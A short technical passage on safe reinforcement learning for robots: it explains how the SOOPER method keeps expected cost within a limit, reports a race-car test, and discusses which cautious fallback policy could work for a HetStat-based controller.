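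SOOPER provably keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability. The proof assumes known bounds on how abruptly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, a model with well-calibrated uncertainty, and a cautious policy that is safe. In practice, SOOPER estimates uncertainty from an ensemble of networks, so the guarantee depends on how reliably those networks disagree in new situations. In a test on a real race car, SOOPER sent 60 commands a second to steer around three tyres. It stayed within the limit throughout training and earned about twice the reward of its cautious policy.

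A HetStat policy that acts at random can't serve as the cautious policy, because it gives no protection in the unfamiliar states where the robot needs a fallback. Executing the policy's mean action instead would work only if the zero command were safe, but a race car that stops steering and accelerating can still coast into a tyre.

A policy trained on the coherent reward is a better candidate for a fallback because it can learn to return to demonstrated states. It would first have to practise returning in a simulator, with an added safety penalty, and the engineer would have to check it against that penalty before relying on it.
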